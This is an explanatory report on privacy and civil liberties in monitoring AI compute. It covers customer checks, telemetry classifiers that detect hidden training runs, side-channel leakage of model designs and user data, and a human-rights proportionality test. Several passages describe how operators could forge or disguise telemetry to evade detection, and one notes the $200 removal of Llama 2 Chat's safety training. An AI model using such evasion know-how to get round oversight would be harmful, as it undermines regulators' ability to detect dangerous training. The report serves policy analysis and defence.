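# Privacy and civil liberties in monitoring how compute is used

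## What compute monitoring is and whom it can harm

Compute monitoring means collecting information about who uses the processing power behind AI systems, what they run on it, and where the chips are. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for that processing power, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Cloud companies already monitor compute as much as they need to bill customers. Governments and researchers have proposed much more monitoring, mostly so that a regulator could learn of a very large AI project early. But records detailed enough to identify such a project can also expose a hospital's patient information, a company's plans, or the identities of a government's critics.

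### Chips, data centres and rented compute

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at the same time. A GPU needs a host server with conventional processors, memory and storage, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress and the public. Companies fill data centres with racks of these servers. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI uses the H100 as a unit of computing capacity. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million Google TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s because a TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times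 as many operations a second.

Few AI developers own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A company that rents out computing power is a compute provider. "Operator" is a broader term that also covers developers that run their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rule that binds a handful of firms would reach most of the world's AI work. It would also affect many people who are not building frontier models, because the best-known developers account for less than half of the total, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports.

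Developers use chips for training and for inference. Training uses enormous amounts of text, images or other data to adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run needs far more compute than one answer, but models give so many answers that inference also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. A training or inference job is called a workload.

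Anyone who knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can estimate the size of the job without opening a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early case for governing AI through its hardware, puts an H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that a real job achieves 30% of it. At that rate, 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) take about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. Privacy arguments about compute depend on this difference between content (the customer's code, data and model weights) and non-content data (everything else on record about the customer and the job, such as name, payment and chip-hours).

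### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Several proposals for discreet monitoring depend on standard tools of cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the usual definitions.

Encryption turns readable data into a form that conceals its meaning. Reversing it, which NIST's *encryption* entry calls decryption, requires the right key. Encryption protects data well while it sits on a disk or travels over a network. But chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, so a customer who rents a machine is still trusting whoever runs it.

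A hash function takes a file of any length and produces a short output of fixed length, which NIST's *hash function* entry likens to a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the file, or find two different files with the same output. A developer could give an inspector the hash of a training program today and show the program only if a dispute arose later. A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the program in between. Hashing is bad at hiding guessable information such as company names, because anyone with a list of names can hash them all and look for a match.

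A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check shows who signed the message and that it has not changed since. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature does not keep the message secret. A chip that holds a private key can sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which is called attestation.

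### What there is to watch, and who might watch it

Monitoring can aim at customers, at workloads or at the location of chips, and these call for quite different records.

A government monitors customers by imposing a know-your-customer rule, which requires providers to identify who is renting from them and keep a record. Governments want such a rule because they can learn little about how compute is used from satellite photographs and ownership records. A regulator may know that Microsoft owns a building full of GPUs without knowing whose model is being trained inside.

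Workload monitoring means finding out what chips are being used for. The operator already has some of this information. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper, lists the number and type of chips a customer uses, the times of use and the volume of internet traffic. These data give hints about the workload, because a cluster that serves users needs constant traffic with the outside world, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. More detailed technical readings (telemetry), such as power draw and memory use, may add more. Reading the content itself is a far bigger step. It is also less informative than one might expect, because a chip receives only a long sequence of very low-level instructions, which Sastry and colleagues note are not always legible.

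Location monitoring tracks where AI chips are. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip. Every chip would have a unique identifier so that auditors could trace diverted ones. Another approach is to check a chip's location after sale, which is the aim of the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025.

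The harm that monitoring can do depends as much on who is watching as on what they watch. A billing record that is harmless in the provider's accounts department could be valuable to a foreign government. The compute provider runs the machines, so it inevitably learns something about how customers use them. It may also be a competitor, as when Anthropic rents from Google, whose parent company also owns Google DeepMind. A chip maker normally can't track its chips after they ship, but it could if they sent back signed reports. The customer's own government can compel disclosure and can also prosecute. A foreign government can gain access through a provider or chip maker under its jurisdiction, so a French firm renting from an American company has to consider both governments. An international body might one day inspect data centres under a treaty, with staff from rival countries.

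### Why governments want this visibility

Compute is the easiest input to advanced AI to detect because so much hardware is needed. Developers can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues write that before October 2023, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that month, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, and it began the process of introducing customer checks on foreigners renting compute on that scale.

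Monitoring compute can provide early warning, and it can also help trace a model that causes harm. A provider that knows its customers can help identify who deployed the model and shut it down. Governments that restrict chip exports also want to know whether smugglers are moving the chips. Sastry and colleagues add an argument from international stability, citing the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure in the United States to build more. Large investments in compute might produce the same fear if outsiders can't check their purpose.

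None of these aims requires reading everyone's files. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which describes a classifier for recognising training runs, argues that regulators are more likely to adopt monitoring that resists evasion and protects the privacy of law-abiding users.

### Who stands to lose

Compute monitoring can harm the people whose data is processed on the chips, most of whom have never heard of the compute provider. Suppose a hospital rents GPUs to run a diagnostic model over its patients' scans. A regulator would learn nothing about any patient from a monthly report of the hospital's chip-hours, but an inspector who could read the workload would have the scans. The danger to this group comes almost entirely from monitoring that exposes the content of workloads. As a mitigating factor, Sastry and colleagues note that most of the schemes they discuss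 target corporate developers, not consumers.

Customers with trade secrets are in a worse position, because non-content data alone can hurt them. If a start-up that normally rents 500 chips booked 20,000 for the spring, a rival who saw the booking would learn that a new model was coming and roughly what it would cost to match. Frontier developers guard such figures closely, sometimes from most of their own staff. Hackers could expose these figures, and Sastry and colleagues point out that an official who leaves the regulator for a competing firm could also take the knowledge along. Providers also have secrets, such as the location and capacity of their data centres.

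Researchers and dissidents can be harmed by having their names on file. A graduate student in an authoritarian country might rent a few GPUs to train a model that reconstructs censored posts. A know-your-customer record would give the police the student's name and payment trail without their needing to see any code. A rule that applied only to the very largest customers would not affect this student, but a rule that covered every rental would, as would a narrow rule that a later government widened.

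Compute monitoring can also harm states with military secrets. If a defence ministry installs foreign-made chips in a secret data centre, and those chips report their location to the manufacturer, the manufacturer will know where the data centre is, and its home government may soon know too. The number of chips would reveal the scale of the work. Sastry and colleagues warn that government data centres, especially military ones, may be particularly sensitive to disclosure, and spies already target the semiconductor supply chain.

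Putting all these records in one place creates a further risk for everybody in them. Sastry and colleagues describe a regulator's full picture of frontier AI development as a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage. A thief might even learn from it how to build more capable systems, so the reporting rule could help spread the technology it was meant to control.

### What the early advocates said about civil liberties

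Proponents of compute governance have themselves acknowledged these risks. The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues had 19 authors from universities, research institutes and industry, including several from OpenAI, and it called suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". Its authors disagreed about which of the mechanisms they described would be desirable. They warned that governing compute could infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that careless approaches to workload monitoring were "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. They also said that governments should work out how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a chip registry before building one. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) repeated the warning for a legal and policy audience and added that "some things are better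 ungoverned".

The main remedy Sastry and colleagues proposed was to keep monitoring away from small users. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules limited to them would exempt nearly all computing. They put the price of 10^26 operations at no less than $100 million, more than any consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford. That figure was if anything too cautious, since their assumed price of $5.60 per chip-hour gives more than $500 million. They argued that customer checks on direct buyers at that scale would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. They also recommended technology that discloses less (ideally a single bit indicating whether a job complied), regular review of the rules, and legal safeguards such as judicial review. They would reserve advance controls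 for cases where the harm would be too grave to put right afterwards, which is already a rough test of justification.

The argument from scale is good, but it will weaken over time. When the paper appeared in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this, and also conceded that the line between consumer hardware and worrying AI hardware might blur.

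Later writers are less confident that good design can settle the matter. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that checks on cloud customers are incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules. The paper also casts doubt on whether monitoring content would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required, even with privacy-protecting techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, calling the tensions over privacy, sovereignty and political feasibility "structural, not incidental" and saying that better engineering alone cannot resolve them. That seems right, though engineering can still do a lot to protect privacy. A proof that discloses only one bit would protect the privacy of the hospital's patients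 and most of the start-up's secrets. But somebody still has to choose the question that the bit answers, and a government able to ask whether a job was too large could later ask whether it involved a forbidden subject.

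## Working out what monitoring records reveal

Anyone reviewing a monitoring scheme should first list each data field it would collect. Terms like "metadata" and "usage data" are too vague, because they cover both a monthly total of chip-hours and measurements of a chip's electric current taken millions of times a second. The reviewer can then ask what someone could work out from each field, which is often more than the scheme's designers had in mind.

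### Making the inventory

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made a good start on such a list, drawing on conversations with large and small compute providers and on the providers' privacy policies. For each type of data, they noted what a regulator could check with it, whether providers already collect it, and whether a customer could falsify it.

A privacy review should also record how often the scheme takes each reading, whose name is attached to it, how long it is kept, who would receive it, and what else that recipient could infer from it. Monitoring can reduce privacy even when it uses data a provider already collects, because that data may never have left the provider. For example, Amazon knows which card a customer pays with, but the government usually doesn't.

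Suppose a rule required cloud companies to report the name, chip-hours and second-by-second power draw of every customer renting more than 1,000 chips, so that a regulator could find undeclared training runs. An inventory of these fields would show that the provider has the name and chip-hours for billing, probably has the power readings for maintenance, and doesn't need the name to decide whether a job was training. The provider could therefore test each job itself and send the regulator the name only if the test indicated training. This option is easy to miss if the proposal describes all three fields as usage data.

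### The ladder of disclosure

Compute data can be roughly ranked by how much it reveals about a customer's work, from records that reveal little to the work itself. Code, training data and weights are content, and everything ranked below them is non-content data.

| Data, from least to most revealing | Who normally has it | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Provider, payment companies | Who the customer is, and where and when they log in |
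| Chip-hours | Provider | The largest job the customer could have run, its cost and its timing |
| Power and other telemetry | Operator, sometimes other customers sharing the chip | Whether the job is training, and some of the model's design |
| Network traffic | Provider, internet companies along the route | Which model is answering, and roughly what about |
| Code | Customer | The developer's methods |
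| Training data | Customer | Personal records, licensed works, business secrets |
| Model weights | Customer | The finished model, ready to run |

For someone whose identity is the secret, like the student training a model on censored posts, the bottom rung is already the most dangerous.

Heim and colleagues found that, besides a name and card number, account records can include tax identifiers, government identity documents, the language set on a device, and cookies describing websites the user visited earlier. Customers can fake much of this information, so it is a weak way to catch a determined criminal, while law-abiding customers provide their real details.

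Chip-hours are much harder to falsify because the provider counts them. An estimate of computing based on chip-hours is an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have split the time among several. That limit still rules out nearly all of a provider's customers, because very few rent enough compute to train a frontier model. A regulator that only wants a list of customers who could be training one does not need more detailed records.

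Operators collect telemetry to keep machines healthy and find waste, and some of it describes individual jobs in detail. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) presents a way to use it to tell whether arithmetic or memory access was holding a job back, and how evenly the job used its GPUs. Telemetry may also be linked to named users. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes software for planning inference jobs, draws on the records of every user of a computing cluster, with detailed statistics for about 92% of jobs. It stores each user as a salted hash (a hash with extra data mixed in to make names harder to guess). But if a user always gets the same hash, anyone with the records can still follow that person's work from job to job.

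More than one party can observe network traffic. The provider meters data moving in and out of its clusters. An internet company along the route can record the size and timing of every packet (a small unit of data sent over a network), even though encryption hides the contents. Inside the data centre, the pattern of traffic between chips shows which ones are working on the same job.

Heim and colleagues report that providers typically cannot, by design, retain or inspect code, training data or weights. The weights are the most sensitive of these because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

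A monitor can reach this material through the hardware as well as through the customer's files. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss a device that would read an AI chip's memory directly to check claims about a model's architecture. That memory also holds the model's weights, so Petrie and Aarne would have the device check the claims locally and issue only a signed certificate.

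How intrusive a monitoring scheme has to be depends on what the regulator wants to know. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognise large training runs, and estimate their size, from data they mostly already had. Providers would need to see a developer's code or data to confirm which dataset it used or whether it had run a particular safety test.

### What the cloud companies promise

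Amazon, Microsoft and Google have promised their customers not to access this content, with exceptions. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, compares their promises. All three companies offer encryption and confidential computing, in which a job runs in a hardware-protected area that the cloud company cannot read. Microsoft and Amazon also let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that the company can hand over only scrambled files.

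The providers' contracts differ more than their technology. Amazon agrees not to access or use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and responds only to demands for data made through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order. It also says that it builds no back doors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's looser terms allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, though they also commit it to security measures that include encryption.

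These promises protect the top three rungs, with gaps. Data in use is not covered by ordinary encryption but is covered by confidential computing, which customers may have to switch on. A company that insists on legal process will still obey a court order for anything it can read. A customer that combines confidential computing with its own keys is much better protected than one that relies on the contract.

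The provider can still see the lower four rungs, because it needs account details and chip-hours to bill customers and telemetry to keep its machines running. Encryption hides the content of network traffic but not its volume or timing.

A monitoring rule can conflict with these promises even if it never mentions content. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Nobody can tell from chip-hours what a model can do. Lu points out that the draft didn't specify how to determine a model's capabilities, and that such a rule could push providers to examine data they had promised not to examine, or to build tools to decrypt it. Lu accepts reporting of objective measures, such as the processing power a customer used, but considers compelled access to encrypted content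 constitutionally suspect.

### Telling training from inference

Several researchers have tried to tell whether a job is training a model without looking at the job's content. They can do this because training and inference put different demands on a chip. Both run the model forwards, but only training also requires the chip to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, and then update the weights.

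In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories) to detect ML training from nine readings built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training, which would mean many false alarms across thousands of customers. It did almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty, so a monitor used only to detect training wouldn't need to store weeks of telemetry.

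An operator could forge these readings, because software under its control reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, but keeping only one sample in 256 made little difference to the result. An auditor who kept the other samples would mostly just learn more about the customer. An auditor would also need physical access to the machines, probably with staff permanently on site, which is itself an intrusion.

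Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on work that the operator had declared, which was idling and the two stages of answering a prompt. The detector raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, which makes that result less impressive. All the AI jobs used one small model with 168 million weights.

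Operators who disguise their training can lower the accuracy of some detectors.

Kimpson's method has a privacy problem that the other two avoid. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and the detector was in alarm almost continuously when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. To avoid constant investigations, an operator would have to declare everything it ran and let the verifier record a sample of each kind of work. A company with a varied research programme would therefore be giving the verifier a full list of its activities.

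Measuring the power draw of a whole data centre should reveal less about individual customers, but there is less evidence that it works. Large training runs can be visible at that scale. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which made a data centre's power draw jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for readings from a whole building, but had only simulated data to test it on.

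These experiments were all far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight GPUs at once, and the two current-probe studies used one. Heim and colleagues had already warned that classifiers might do worse in a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary more than in a laboratory. They thought even a 5% error rate could be too high if providers had to report their customers to a regulator.

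### Why "only metadata" is not a full answer

Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because the classifier has no access to weights, training data or code. That is a fair description of the classifier, but someone else could learn other things by running different software on the same readings. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that researchers have used physical signals to recover the design of models and to reconstruct users' text. Kulp co-wrote one of the papers on reconstructing text.

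Monitoring records can reveal a fair amount about a model's design. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. They used only power and temperature, two of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, though they took them about seven times a second. They identified a model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and classified its number of layers and attention heads (two basic features of its design) without error. Their attacker needed no administrator rights and could be another customer renting part of the same GPU. The researchers had measured these models in advance, so a secret new design would probably be harder to identify.

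Weights are much harder to steal this way. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted some of a model's weights by measuring a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at close range, and they could still detect leakage from a metre away through glass. But in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that 200,000 recordings were too few to produce a working copy of ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model, even in a simulation with no measurement noise. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer of a model took more than ten million recordings. On this evidence, a regulator could not rebuild a frontier model from once-a-second power readings.

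Power readings can also expose ordinary users, because a chip's power draw can depend on what they have typed. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines models that compress a conversation's history into a block of numbers and reuse it for later answers. Those numbers can affect which parts of the model run next, and therefore how much power the chip draws. On a shared GPU, an ordinary account with access to the whole chip's power readings could predict another user's age better than a baseline guess, without seeing any messages or replies. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the researchers knew the model, could make it process the same public text repeatedly, and used synthetic profiles instead of real customers. Still, a reviewer who considered only the field's label, "power draw", would miss that it can reveal information about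 a user's age.

Encrypted traffic reveals more about users. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models and analysed only the size, timing and direction of the packets. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They identified the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, when a random guess would be right one time in six. For groups of AI agents working together, they identified which of ten categories the task belonged to, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Their classifiers always chose from a short list of known possibilities, which a real eavesdropper wouldn't have.

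A narrower attack may be more practical. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from background traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major AI services now pad their messages and send words in batches to make such attacks harder, but *Whisper Leak* reports that models remain at risk despite batching. A monitor that only needs to know whether a cluster is serving users could instead record hourly traffic totals, which lack the packet sizes and timings these attacks depend on.

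When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leaks to Nvidia, the company replied that telemetry should be disabled for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A rule that required telemetry would force the most careful customers to go against this advice, unless the readings went only to a monitor that other users of the machine could not access.

Most of this research assumes an outsider with very limited access. A provider or regulator could learn more, because it could combine power readings with the customer's name, chip-hours and traffic. Heim and colleagues, who favour using such data, concede in a footnote that analysing some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

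Stored readings can also become more revealing as methods improve. Chaudhuri and colleagues believed their study was the first to extract a transformer's design from a GPU's power and temperature. A provider that had archived such readings in 2023 as harmless maintenance data could have learned two years later that they contained clues to the design of its customers' models.

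## Deciding whether monitoring is necessary and proportionate

Once reviewers know what a monitoring scheme would reveal, they have to decide whether the government has a good enough reason to collect it. Human rights law has a test for this, developed by courts and UN bodies mostly for wiretaps and phone records. The government must show that its scheme has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, can achieve that aim, intrudes no more than the alternatives would, and does less harm than it prevents. It must also provide safeguards, and a remedy for people it wrongs.

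### Where the test comes from

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 167 states had ratified by 2014, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The article doesn't list steps for deciding whether an interference is allowed, but later UN documents do. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) says that interference is unlawful if no law provides for it, and that interference a law provides for can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), drew the other steps from later decisions and put the burden of proof on the government.

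Campaigners wanted something stricter, and a worldwide consultation of civil-society groups and experts produced the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), better known as the Necessary and Proportionate Principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, helped draft them, and its *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019) counts more than 400 organisations among the signatories. The Principles are not law, and the drafters acknowledge in a legal commentary, EFF and ARTICLE 19's *Necessary & Proportionate* (2014), that international bodies have not endorsed everything in them.

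The test protects people more clearly than companies, although the European Court of Human Rights has ruled in favour of two Irish organisations whose communications Britain monitored. It also covers more than the content of messages. OHCHR considers collecting communications metadata an interference with privacy even if nobody looks at it. A cloud customer's account records easily count as such metadata. A chip's power draw is a less obvious case, but it comes closer when the readings can hint at a user's age, as in one of the experiments described earlier.

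### Applying the test to three designs

The following three schemes are ordered from least to most intrusive. Under large-run reporting, a developer gives the regulator its name, the date and the amount of compute whenever it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under continuous telemetry, every operator of a large cluster streams power and memory readings to the regulator around the clock. Under content inspection, officials may read a developer's code and training data.

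The legal basis must be public, and precise enough for people to foresee whom officials may watch and when. OHCHR adds that the law should limit how long surveillance lasts and set out how officials may use and store the data, and that secret interpretations do not count as law. A requirement to report large runs easily meets this standard, provided the law defines a single run, since a developer could otherwise split one job into several. A statute for continuous telemetry would have to be longer, naming both the readings and the questions the regulator may use them to answer, because the same power trace can show that a job is training or help someone work out the model's design. The UN Human Rights Committee also calls for a separate decision in each case, by an authority designated by law, so a standing right to inspect the contents of any customer's files would be hard to defend.

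National security and public safety both count as legitimate aims, and EFF and ARTICLE 19 write that states seldom have difficulty with this step before the European Court. Frank La Rue, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, warned in 2013 that states could use a vague idea of national security to target activists and journalists. The Principles therefore follow Germany's Constitutional Court, which required a concrete threat to life, liberty or the foundations of the state before police could search a computer. Stopping someone from training a model to design a pathogen would meet that standard. Staying ahead of a rival country in AI probably would not. The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies and civil-society groups, warns governments not to treat geopolitical competition as unlimited justification.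 All three schemes could claim the same aim, but its exact wording matters for the later steps.

A scheme must also have some chance of working. A regulator that relies on reports of large runs learns only about developers who obey the law, and misses dangerous small models. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which used fewer than 10^23 operations to reach superhuman performance at predicting protein structures. They also describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Continuous telemetry could expose some hidden training, although researchers have tested the classifiers for detecting it on only a few chips at a time. Content inspection can settle questions that reports and telemetry can't, such as whether a developer used a forbidden dataset, as long as the developer shows inspectors the real files.

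The hardest step is usually the test of less intrusive means. European judges place "necessary" somewhere between "indispensable" and "useful". The Principles are stricter, and permit surveillance only when it is the only way to achieve the aim or the means least likely to infringe human rights. A regulator that wants a list of frontier developers can get one from developers' reports of large runs and check it against providers' billing records, so continuous telemetry would fail the test for that aim. If the aim is to find developers who lie, reports can't achieve it, and telemetry becomes a serious candidate. The regulator would still have to explain why it needs the raw readings, when a sealed device on site could analyse them and pass on only the alarms. Content inspection is easiest to justify after other evidence has pointed to a particular run.

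Even the least intrusive method that works may do too much harm. OHCHR argues that a government can't justify searching a haystack by pointing to the needles it hopes to find, and has to weigh the effect on the haystack against the harm it wants to prevent. For large-run reports, the haystack is a few wealthy companies whose main worry is leaks, but for continuous telemetry it is everyone whose work runs on a large cluster, including the hospital with its patients' scans. Laws that make phone and internet companies store customers' metadata in case the police want it later are a close parallel, and OHCHR found them "neither necessary nor proportionate". European judges have reached similar conclusions about blanket retention.

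OHCHR quotes the Human Rights Committee's view that interference with privacy must meet the same standard whatever a person's nationality or location. That makes it harder to justify customer checks that apply only to foreigners, as President Biden's order envisaged.

The remaining step is to assess safeguards and remedies. OHCHR found that internal safeguards were ineffective without outside monitoring and that judges in several countries were rubber-stamping requests, so it favoured oversight by all branches of government and an independent civilian agency. People can seek a remedy only if they know they have been affected. A developer that files a report on a large run knows what the government has on record, but a cloud customer whose power readings set off an alarm may never find out unless the law requires the regulator to tell them. The UN Human Rights Committee says people should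 be able to learn what personal data a database holds on them and request corrections. For telemetry, that should include the right to have a mistaken alarm deleted.

### What false alarms do to the balance

A detector that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose developers carry out 10,000 training runs in a year, of which 10 are prohibited, and a detector catches 98% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The best telemetry classifiers have done about this well at the easier task of recognising training.

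| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited runs | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Permitted runs | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 209.6 | 9,790.4 | 10,000 |

The detector flags about 210 runs, of which about 10 are prohibited. If every flag entitled inspectors to read the developer's code and data, they would carry out about 20 unjustified searches for each justified one.

Most of the detector's flags are wrong because prohibited runs are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs were prohibited, 84% of its flags would be right. With only 10 prohibited runs, it would have to cut the share of permitted runs it wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.1% for even half its flags to be right.

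A regulator has easier ways to increase the share of flags that are correct. It could use a compute threshold to exclude small runs. If that left 100 runs to check, including all 10 prohibited ones, the detector would wrongly flag about two, and 10 of its 12 flags would be correct. If the dangerous runs are large, a high threshold can therefore make detection more reliable while also sparing small users. The regulator could also apply a second test to the 210 flagged runs. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 14 runs would remain flagged, nearly 10 of them correctly. Two tests that both rely on a chip's power draw are unlikely to be independent, so asking the developer for an explanation might work better.

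Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms because it tests every chip repeatedly. In Kimpson's experiment with a current probe, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 700 to 150,000 a day. Even at the low end, an alarm from a single chip would not justify suspecting anyone, let alone searching their files.

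A sensible verifier would wait for many alarms at once. If each false alarm lasted five seconds, only one or two of the 10,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, whereas a large hidden training run should set off hundreds or thousands together. But chips working on the same permitted job might all give false alarms together, for instance after a software update, and a test on one chip can't show how often that would happen.

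### The case for watching only the largest runs

The best argument for Sastry and colleagues' plan to exempt small users is that monitoring in advance is needed only for harms too large to compensate. Regulators usually impose a fine or damages after someone causes harm, which spares everyone else from supervision, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. If only a few enormous runs could lead to one, only those runs justify monitoring.

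The argument depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train. Heim and colleagues concede that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. They reply that the most capable models will still come from a small number of developers as long as more compute keeps producing better models, so a regulator that watches the largest runs should see new dangers first. That is a good answer if the purpose is early warning, but a poor one if last year's best model was already dangerous, because a much smaller developer will soon be able to match it unobserved.

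Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. A government can also set a separate threshold for a particular danger. Biden's order, for example, set one of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. But a regulator that keeps lowering its threshold as dangerous models come to need less compute will eventually monitor the small users it meant to exempt.

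### The case for watching nearly every large cluster

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much wider monitoring in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that fears AI will cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22.

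These limits work together. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10^24.

Before a run between the two compute limits, the developer would have to show officials all its training code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Officials would log every access to the data and could not take copies away. They would be inspecting the contents of projects 10,000 times smaller than those that large-run reports would cover. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about price and efficiency, 10^22 operations cost about $50,000, which a hospital or university laboratory could afford. The draft lets officials make approval easier for medical technology, but it doesn't clearly exempt a hospital from showing them its patients' scans.

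The justification for monitoring is the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and that governments take strict precautions against far less likely disasters, such as nuclear accidents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, lighter monitoring would fail because one undetected project could be fatal. Voluntary declarations wouldn't help either, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

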